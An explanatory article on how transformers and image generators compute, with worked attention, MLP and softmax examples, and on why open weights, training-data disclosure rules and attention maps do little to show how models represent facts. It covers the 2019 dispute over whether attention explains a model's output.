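# Why transformers and their training data are hard to understand, and attempts to picture and explain them

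## How transformers and image generators work

A transformer is a type of neural network, which is a long numerical calculation whose constants are set by training on examples. Nearly all large language models are transformers, including the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Transformers also do much of the computation in software that labels or generates pictures. Many developers let anyone download their trained models, and a few also publish the training data. Researchers can read every number in such a model, but they usually cannot say how it represents even a simple fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. People have tried to understand and explain these models with pictures of their insides, teaching tools and searches through training data, all of which assume some knowledge of how the models work.

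Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper on machine translation. They wanted a network that could process all the words of a sentence at once, while the leading systems of the time went through them in order. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and beat every earlier system at translating English into German. It had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Most language models since then keep only the decoder (hence "decoder-only") and have many more layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 96 layers, compared with 6 in the 2017 decoder.

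### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

The lecture slides *Review of language models*, from Stanford CS 221M, use the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" as a recurring example. Given this prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text.

First, a program splits the prompt into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The program does not always split words where a reader would. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "empowers", which becomes "em" and "powers". Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of model internals, has an entry for something inside GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that responds to the "E" at the start of "Eiffel", so GPT-2 probably splits that word too. For simplicity, the example here treats each of the five words as one token.

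The model then looks up each token in a large table to get a row of numbers called the token's embedding. In the 2017 model, each row held 512 numbers and the vocabulary had about 37,000 tokens, so the table alone contained about 19 million weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set by training. Attention, the next operation, takes no account of word order by itself, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be hard to tell apart. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each embedding a second list of numbers, built from sines and cosines, that depends only on the token's position.

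Each of the five positions now has its own list of numbers, and from here on every layer adds something to these lists. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running total at a position the residual stream. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, has the whole of a modern transformer block in two lines:

$$h = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$
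$$h_{\text{out}} = h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$

Here x is the stream as it enters the block, and Norm rescales it to keep the numbers in a manageable range. The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so the information a layer adds stays there until a later layer subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the stream as a channel that carries information between distant layers. The channel is crowded because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

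### Attention, worked by hand

The prompt "The Space Needle is in" ends with the same token as the Eiffel prompt, and that token has the same embedding in both. For the model to predict Seattle after one prompt and Paris after the other, information from the earlier words has to reach the last position, and attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions.

An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three weight matrices and so obtains three shorter lists, a query, a key and a value. The usual gloss is that the query stands for what a position is looking for, the key for what a position offers to match, and the value for what it passes on if the match is good. Stacking the lists for all positions into matrices Q, K and V gives the formula of the 2017 paper:

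$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of a query or key. The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1: it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.

A decoder blocks every position from drawing on later ones by setting their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. A head at the position of "Tower" can therefore use only "The", "Eiffel" and "Tower" itself. In this example, d is 4 and the query at "Tower" is (1, 1, 1, 1). These numbers are invented, and a query in a real head would have 64 or 128 of them.

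| Position | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Tower | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| The | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, so the weight on "Eiffel" is 7.39 divided by 11.11, or 0.67. If the value at "Eiffel" is (10, 0), the value at "Tower" is (0, 10) and the value at "The" is (0, 0), the head's result is their weighted sum, (6.7, 2.4). Another matrix maps this result to the full width of the stream, and the model adds it to the stream at "Tower". That position now contains some information about which tower the text refers to.

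Dividing by √d keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with d. Without the division, the scores in the example would be 4, 2 and 0, and the weights would be 0.87 for "Eiffel" and 0.12 and 0.02 for the others. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, as in their model, a typical undivided score would be around 8 in size, and since e^8 is nearly 3,000, one position would often take almost all the weight. They suspected that this stalls training, because small changes to the model's parameters then have almost no effect on the output.

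The 2017 model had eight heads per layer, and each could match on something different. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer act independently and that their outputs add. They also separated two operations that the formula combines. One pair of matrices determines which positions a head draws on, and another pair determines what information it moves from them. A weight of 0.67 on "Eiffel" therefore doesn't show what the head moved from that position, which is one reason people have long disputed what attention weights explain.

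### The MLP and its neurons

After attention, each position goes through the MLP (multilayer perceptron) on its own. The 2017 version is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

In that model W₁ turned the 512 numbers of the stream into 2,048, the max operation set the negative ones to zero, and W₂ brought the result back to 512. Each of the 2,048 intermediate numbers belongs to one neuron. Neuron i has a list of input weights wᵢ (a column of W₁), a bias bᵢ and a list of output weights vᵢ (a row of W₂). Its activation is

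$$a_i=\max(0,\;x\cdot w_i+b_i)$$

and it adds aᵢ times vᵢ to the stream. With a bias of −1, an input for which x · wᵢ is 3 gives an activation of 2, and one for which x · wᵢ is 0.5 gives nothing. So a neuron checks the stream for one pattern and, to the extent that it finds it, adds another. The Stanford slides put about 70% of a model's weights in the MLPs and note that only a few neurons have large activations at any one time.

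*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how such a layer could hold a fact. If a neuron responds to "Golden Gate Bridge" and an output stands for "in San Francisco", a single large weight between them would be enough to activate the output whenever the neuron is active. Similarly, an Eiffel Tower neuron could have output weights that favour "Paris". This is an idealization, since many real neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

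Most current models use a gated MLP, here in the notation of *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026):

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\,[\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\,]$$

SiLU is a smooth version of max(0, z), and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A neuron is now one entry of the product in the brackets. It has two lists of input weights, while the older kind had one. Its activation can also fall well below zero, which makes it harder to describe a neuron as a detector that is either on or off.

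### From the last position to the next token

After the final block, only the stream at the last position, the one for "in", is used to predict the next token. The unembedding matrix holds one list of weights per vocabulary entry, and multiplying the stream by it gives every entry a score, or logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If "Paris", "the" and "London" were the only candidates and had logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Users can often set a "temperature", a number that the program divides the logits by before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits and raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.87, while a high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The program then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the calculation again. After "Paris", it might add "the",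 "city" and "of" in turn.

Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers. It can only multiply the current token's embedding by the unembedding, so the best it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A transformer needs layers to do anything more. Without them, it would make the same prediction for a sentence about the Eiffel Tower as for one about the Space Needle if both ended in "in".

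*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the standard account of how the layers process a prompt like this one. Information about the subject gathers at the subject's last token (here, "Tower"), and attention brings it, along with what the MLPs have added, to the position where the model makes its prediction. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found that, across four model architectures and eight families of prompts, the kind of answer (a capital city, say) emerged at the final position in the middle layers, and the particular answer only in the late ones. The prompts were short and tightly controlled, so it is unclear how far this order holds in ordinary text.

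The weights are the same for every prompt. The activations, meaning the numbers that the model computes along the way, are new each time.

### Training

At the start all the weights are random, and so are the predictions. Training takes a passage of real text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and measures the error. The usual measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "Paris" got 0.24, the error is 1.43; if it got 0.67, the error is 0.40. Calculus then yields, for every weight, the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and the training program shifts each weight a little way downhill:

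$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial w}$$

With a step size η of 0.001 and a slope of 2, one update changes a single weight from 0.500 to 0.498. Training the smaller of the two 2017 models took 100,000 rounds of such updates, each using about 25,000 tokens of source text and about 25,000 of translation. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

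*Understanding Transformers Using A Minimal Example* (Timm, 2025) demonstrates the process with a very small model. It has about 10,000 weights and a vocabulary of 19 tokens, and its training text is 19 short sentences such as "chili tastes spicy" and "i like sour so i like lemon". Timm held back one sentence, "i like spicy so i like chili". After 10,000 training steps, the model completed it correctly, and in the last layer the list of numbers at the final "like" had come to resemble the embedding of "chili". One held-out sentence is weak evidence of generalization, since only four foods could plausibly fill the gap. Timm chose the sentences, the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody wrote a rule that connects spicy with chili, and no line of code shows how the model gets from one to the other. The same is true of the connection between Paris and the Eiffel Tower in a model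 a hundred million times the size.

After this first phase, developers usually train the text predictor further to turn it into an assistant. They train it on examples of good answers, on comparisons between better and worse answers, and on tasks with checkable results. This training adjusts the same weights in the same kind of small steps.

### What current models have changed

At first sight, transformers have changed less since GPT-2 than one might expect. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, by the machine-learning researcher and author Raschka, compares GPT-2 with models from 2024 and 2025 and remarks on how similar their structure still is. According to Raschka, the common changes are the gated MLP, a way of marking position by rotating queries and keys, and grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Grouped-query attention has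 nearly replaced the classic multi-head kind. In a gallery of 101 models, Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 65 that use attention from the grouped-query family and only 3 that use classic multi-head attention.

Many of the largest models of 2026 replace the single MLP in a layer with a "mixture of experts", a large set of small MLPs from which a router picks a few for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) it uses only 104 billion of them on any one token, with 16 of 896 experts active. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the model has no position markers and that 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which carries forward a state of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. The formula worked through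 above applies, with modifications, only to the other 24 layers.

Even the residual stream is no longer always a plain running sum. DeepSeek-V4 widens it into several parallel streams and mixes them between layers with learned matrices. Kimi K3 lets a layer use attention scores to draw on the streams of earlier layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) returns to the older encoder-decoder design, with 20 layers for each part. Most explanations of transformers, and most interpretability research, assume the simpler design. They still apply to these models in outline, but the details need checking for each model.

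### Image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 tokens. Each patch consists of 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colours), which a learned matrix converts into an embedding. The embeddings then pass through the usual attention and MLP blocks. Each patch can normally attend to later patches as well as earlier ones, since a picture has no natural reading order.

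CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, connects pictures with language. Its two networks, one for images and one for text, each output a list of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with captions from the web. Each training round takes a batch of, say, 1,000 pairs, computes the similarity of every image to every caption, and adjusts the weights so that the 1,000 true matches score higher and the 999,000 mismatches lower. A photograph of the Eiffel Tower is then close to the words "a photo of the Eiffel Tower" in a shared space, and a user can sort pictures by comparing them with written descriptions. Developers still build on the idea. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news page, lists Clipstral, a model from the French company Mistral that puts video clips into the same space as images and text.

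CLIP does not draw anything. Most image generators of recent years are diffusion models, and these learn to draw by learning to clean up. During training the program takes a real image x, mixes in random noise ε, and has a network estimate the noise from the mixture:

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon$$

where α runs from nearly 1 (hardly any noise) to nearly 0 (hardly any image). Take a pixel of 0.5, noise of 1.0 and an α of 0.36. The noisy pixel is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.1, and a network that estimates the noise correctly has thereby recovered the 0.5. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, removes a part of what the network estimates to be noise, and repeats this some dozens of times. There is no hidden original to recover. Each step moves the picture towards something that resembles the training images.

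The image network uses the prompt at every step. A language network first turns the prompt into a list of embeddings. In the image network's attention layers, the queries come from places in the picture and the keys and values come from the words, much as the 2017 decoder used the source sentence. Many systems also run the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Stable Diffusion, the best-known downloadable generator of 2022, used CLIP's text network to produce the embeddings and was trained on images from LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of captioned pictures.

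### Open weights and open data

A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained numbers, and open data if anyone can download its training material as well. People often call both "open source", but the difference matters when explaining a model. Researchers can experiment on the trained model if they have its weights, and if they have the data they can also investigate where its behaviour came from.

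Open weights are now common even among very capable models. DeepSeek-R1 was a prominent example in 2025, followed in 2026 by DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, its successor K3.1 Pro, and Mistral Large 4. Mistral put the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, online in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open models trail the leading proprietary ones. When the K3.1 Pro weights were released, the first publicly available proprietary model to reach the same score was 64 days old, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. (Companies may have had better models in private.) Outside researchers can therefore study the internals of models that are only a few months behind the best on the market.

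Few developers of open models publish their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. The Allen Institute for AI did publish the data for OLMo 3 in 2025, and its OLMo models are the ones whose training text people can search. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project, has a public list of all its training datasets, each of which can be downloaded. *K2-Horizon* (2026) comes with 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 checkpoints (snapshots of the weights at successive points in training) for its six models. So far, models this open have been somewhat weaker. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open releases, gives the largest K2-Horizon model 37.8 points on a general intelligence index, against 48.6 for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model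 released on the same day.

A single model can also combine the two kinds of openness. DR Tulu, a research assistant, has public weights, code and data for the training that made it an assistant. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) still does not count it as fully open, because DR Tulu's developers started from someone else's open-weight model, whose training text is not fully available.

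## Why access to a model does not amount to understanding it

People can download a model and still not understand it, and publishing more would remove only some of the obstacles. If every developer released everything, training data would no longer be secret, and it would be easier to study how the data shaped the weights. But models would still be enormous, and their learned procedures would still be unlabeled. The same model could still be written down in a vast number of equivalent ways, and it may use some concepts that people don't have.

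### Size and missing labels

Reading 70 billion weights at one per second would take about 2,200 years, and reading the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 would take almost 89,000. A computer can read them much faster, but someone has to specify what to look for. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. Weinberg wrote that a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water would only produce "a mountain of computer tape", and you would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in it.

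Size can't be the whole problem, because Timm's model of chili and lemons is small enough for a patient person to read in under three hours, and its weights are no more self-explanatory than a large model's. Programmers usually name the rules they write and may add a comment about their purpose, but no step of training produces such names. The published code of a transformer does contain names, such as "attention" and "MLP", but they refer to parts that the model uses for every fact. To find the weights that matter for Paris, researchers have to run experiments and then label the weights themselves, and their labels may be wrong.

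### Different weights, same function

The numbers are also partly arbitrary. The MLP of the 2017 transformer adds up, over its m neurons, each activation aᵢ times the output weights vᵢ:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=b_2+\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i v_i$$

The layer adds up its neurons' contributions, so the order of the neurons makes no difference. Swapping neurons 1 and 2, by exchanging two columns of W₁, two entries of b₁ and two rows of W₂, leaves the layer's output unchanged for every input. Three neurons have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, and m neurons have m! (m factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to m). For the 2,048 neurons in one layer of the 2017 model, m! has almost 5,900 digits, and the neurons in each layer can be reordered independently. The label "neuron 1,203" therefore identifies only a position in the layer. Two models trained from different random starts could have the same neuron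 at different positions, if both learned it at all.

The residual stream allows even more freedom. Take a rotation matrix R, for which R multiplied by its transpose Rᵀ gives the identity matrix. Multiply everything that enters the stream by R: the embeddings, the position lists and the outputs of all layers. Then multiply every matrix W that takes its input from the stream by Rᵀ on the left. The two changes cancel:

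$$(xR)(R^{\top}W)=xW$$

Suppose the stream has two numbers, (3, 4), and a neuron has input weights (1, 2). Their dot product is 3 + 8 = 11. A quarter turn changes the stream to (−4, 3) and the weights to (−2, 1), and the dot product is 8 + 3 = 11. The neuron behaves as before, but the first number in the stream has gone from 3 to −4. The Norm step does not change this result, because a rotation preserves the length of a list. In models where Norm also multiplies each entry by a learned factor or subtracts the average, one first has to move those operations into the neighbouring matrices. So nothing in the architecture makes the first coordinate of the stream more meaningful than any other direction.

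Neurons cannot be rotated in this way, because the MLP applies max(0, z) to each of them separately. If two neurons have the values (1, −1) before that step, the max operation turns them into (1, 0). If the quarter turn is applied first, the values become (1, 1), the max operation leaves them unchanged, and turning back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Changing the later weights cannot correct this for every input. Reordering the neurons does not change the MLP's output, because each neuron still goes through the max operation by itself. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 also leaves the output unchanged.

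This is a reason to examine individual neurons before individual coordinates of the stream. A neuron may still not stand for anything recognizable, since a network may store more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap (the superposition hypothesis). The symmetries rule out comparing two models number by number, even when the weights are published, but they don't make any one model harder to experiment on, since any of its equivalent versions would do.

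### What training mixes together

Each training update combines the slopes from thousands of tokens. Suppose a sentence about Paris, France, would raise some weight by 0.003 and one about Paris, Texas, would lower it by 0.002. The weight rises by 0.001, and many other pairs of sentences would have had the same effect. After 100,000 updates, the weight holds the running total of all these changes.

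The slope for a sentence also depends on all the other weights at that moment, so the same sentence would have had a different effect earlier or later in training. No part of the finished model belongs to a particular document. The clearest way to find out what a document contributed is to compare the model with one trained without it. Outsiders who have the data, the code and checkpoints like those of K2-Horizon could in principle train that second model. They could hardly do so for each of billions of documents, so researchers estimate the influence of training examples instead.

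### Withheld training data

Outsiders cannot begin to understand most models, because the developers haven't said what the training data was. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its top five sources of licensed data. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Part of the fall may come from a harder test. According to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them stricter. But companies also cooperated less, with only 30% of those the team contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

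IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. DeepSeek and Alibaba released model weights but scored only 32 and 26. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. This makes correct answers harder to explain, because a model may have reasoned through a test question or seen it before.

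The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers must name their main datasets and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. (Small companies can list the top 5%, or the top 1,000 domains.) For each type of content, such as text or images, they report the amount by choosing one of three very broad ranges. They don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources or any individual work. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

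Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes the template for accepting approximate ranges instead of demanding precise figures on size, composition and provenance. The Commission defends the template on the grounds that the law calls only for a summary and also protects trade secrets. Both points are fair, but they concern the rights of authors and companies. Even a perfect summary would be too coarse to help much in explaining a model. It could show that a developer scraped a travel website, but not which pages about the Eiffel Tower ended up in the training text.

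Few public summaries of training content are close to perfect. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four that were labelled as such in a January 2026 search, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. All six companies have since published some. The AI Accountability Lab continues this work on its website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which now counts 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. The website grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both. The best grades mostly go to small or public projects, such as those of the French company Pleias.

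In August, when the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule, the lab complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had said which specific websites it crawled. Most of those using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, hadn't stated which version they used. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

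A summary of training data can get a good grade without letting anyone inspect the data. The summary for Bria 3.2, an image generator, got a B+ and an A. It didn't have to contain much, because the template requires relatively little about licensed material and Bria says it used only licensed material.

### Concepts that people may lack

Full disclosure would also not be enough if a model used concepts that nobody has. The best evidence comes from chess, where AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) devised a way to extract new concepts from AlphaZero and find positions that illustrate them. They taught the concepts to four top grandmasters, who all got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may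 encode chess knowledge that people lack, but that people can learn it.

It is less clear what the grandmasters understood. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarizes a magazine extract from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins, reports that they learned by solving puzzles, without any verbal explanation. Their comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas, though it was hard to judge how complete it was. The sample was only four people, all among the best players in the world. They may also have solved more puzzles because they had acquired a feel for certain positions that they couldn't put into words.

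A feel for the answer might satisfy a chess player, but probably not a physicist. According to the same summary, Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics in Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions fairly soon that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the aim of physics is to understand things from first principles. Krenn thinks new tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. But science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles to practise on.

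It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. They learn largely from text that people wrote, so many of their concepts should be familiar, but training does not require this, because the error measures only how well the model predicts the next token.

### A chip with every wire in view

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how far complete access to a system helps researchers understand it. Many people in neuroscience hoped that enough data would lead to an understanding of the brain, and this worried them. So they applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor, used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors are connected. With that wiring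 diagram, Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip playing Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and record the voltage on every wire.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes what a satisfying explanation of a processor would include. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and may then add the contents of two registers (small stores for numbers). The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Computer science students learn this as undergraduates. The neuroscience methods that the paper tried on the chip found plenty of structure, but nothing close to this description. One analysis sorted the transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type.

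In another experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to Donkey Kong or any other game, so Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

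A researcher can switch off a neuron in a neural network, see that the model no longer answers "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, and wrongly conclude that the neuron stores the tower's location. The neuron may instead do something more general that many other answers also depend on.

But the comparison is not exact, and some of the differences make the network easier to study. Jonas and Kording watched the chip only while it ran whole games, and they suggest that they would have learned more if they could have made it repeat a single operation. Someone studying a language model can get closer to this by choosing the prompts. For example, they can copy activations from the run on the Eiffel Tower prompt into the run on the Space Needle prompt, or the reverse, and see which of them change the answer.

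Networks are harder in another respect, because nobody has a blueprint of a language model's learned procedures to check an explanation against. Jonas and Kording could tell that their methods had failed because they already knew how the processor works. A model's procedures also may not form a neat hierarchy like the one engineers designed into the chip. People do understand the chip, though, so the experiment gives little reason for pessimism about understanding in general. It is good evidence that full access and a standard set of methods can leave you without an explanation, but it doesn't rule out that better methods would find one.

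### Opacity and talk of the "black box"

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and machine learning algorithms themselves, together with the scale at which they are useful. A journalist investigating GPT-6 Astra may face all three at once. An OpenAI engineer with access to the weights and data faces only the last. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and teaching addresses illiteracy, but neither would show the engineer how the model represents a fact.

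Humphreys offers a more exact definition, developed for computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to ever know them all. On a strict reading, every large model is essentially opaque to humans, since nobody could follow all its multiplications. But this depends on which elements count as relevant. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention. Likewise, programmers rarely need to know about individual transistors. If someone found a short and accurate description of how a model recalls the locations of landmarks, most of the multiplications might no longer be relevant, and that part of the model would be much less opaque.

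Others have adjusted the definition of opacity. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which fits the way people learn about models piece by piece. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the limitations of the people looking. The mixing of training effects seems to be an example, because no one, however clever, can recover two changes from their sum alone.

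Writing from the humanities, Dobson (2023) argues in *On reading and interpreting black box deep neural networks* that calling a model a black box serves corporate interests, because it lets companies disavow their own role in building and training it. Companies may also have an interest in keeping their products obscure. Dobson expects the term to fade as methods for examining models improve, although particular models may become obsolete before anyone has examined their inner workings.

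Much of the criticism is right. People at these companies chose the training data, decided what to filter out and picked the examples of good answers for later training. They could describe those choices even though neural networks are hard to understand. But the technical difficulty is real, and researchers run into it even with Apertus, whose developers have published the weights and the data. Even if a company truthfully says that it doesn't know how its model arrived at an answer, it should still tell the public what it trained the model on.

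### Three different things to understand

People may mean different things by understanding a model. Some want to know its architecture, including what attention and MLPs do and how they fit together. They can learn this through study if the model has open weights and published code. That knowledge explains why an attention head at "Tower" cannot use the later word "is", but not how the model connects the tower with Paris.

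Others want to know how one output arose. They need the weights and some experiments on the activations, and also the training data if they want to know where the association came from. Their answer may hold only for the prompt the researchers studied. If a user asks about "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built", the model could produce "Paris" through a different computation.

Many people, including most of those worried about safety, mainly want to predict what a model will do with inputs that nobody has tried. They can predict a lot by testing the model on many prompts without looking inside, just as people predict how a car will behave without knowing much about engines. Such predictions are least reliable for inputs unlike any in the tests, which is where knowledge of the internals would be most valuable. But only some kinds of knowledge would help. Jonas and Kording thought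 their list of crucial transistors was unlikely to hold for other games, while a programmer who knows the chip's instructions can work out what it will do in a game it has never run.

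## Attention maps and the dispute over what they explain

An attention map is a picture of the weights that attention heads computed for one input. In the worked example, the head at "Tower" had weights of 0.67 for "Eiffel", 0.24 for "Tower" itself and 0.09 for "The". *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, a free tool that writes the words in two columns. BertViz draws lines from "Tower" on the left to those three words on the right, with the thickest line going to "Eiffel", and gives each head its own colour.

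For images, attention maps are usually heat maps. Vision transformers often have one extra token that stands for the whole picture. A program takes the last layer's attention weights between this token and the patches, averages them over the heads, and colours each patch by its average weight. With 196 patches, this gives a 14-by-14 grid to lay over the photograph.

Attention maps became the default picture of a transformer partly because they require little extra computation, since the model already computes the weights. The weights also look like percentages, and they connect things that people recognize, such as words or parts of a photograph, while the numbers in the residual stream have no labels. Braşoveanu and Andonie (2022), who surveyed pictures of this kind in *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models*, think that a visualization should be self-explanatory. Part of the trouble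 with attention maps is that they seem to be.

Many of the patterns look meaningful. Vig found heads in GPT-2 that link each word to the one before it, and others that link the items of a list. In one head, after the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", the word "She" had a strong link to "nurse" and "He" a stronger one to "doctor". The model's continuations followed the same stereotype, so the map gave a hint about where to look for the bias. But BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018, has 24 layers of 16 heads, which makes 384 maps for every input, so anyone who shows a single map has picked it from hundreds. Some newer models have fewer maps. Most layers of Kimi K3, for example, have no table of softmax weights to draw.

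### The dispute of 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the common assumption that the words with the highest attention weights are responsible for the output. Its main models were LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word and keeps a running memory. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the LSTM's outputs at all the words, and a final step turned this average into an answer, such as whether a film review was positive.

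If attention weights explain a model's answer, very different weights should give a different answer. In one negative review, the trained model's attention weights pointed to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed other weights that pointed to "was", and the model's score stayed at 0.01, where 0 means negative and 1 means positive. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of 0.006.

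They then searched for such alternatives across datasets of reviews, news stories, hospital records and questions about texts. For each example, they made the weights as different as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference in weights on a scale from 0, for identical weights, to about 0.69, and many results came close to the maximum. Detecting diabetes in hospital records was an exception. When the model had classified a patient as diabetic, changing the weights usually changed the prediction too, probably because such cases depend on a few telltale words.

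Jain and Wallace also compared the weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word's input changes slightly. On film reviews, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation was about 0.65.

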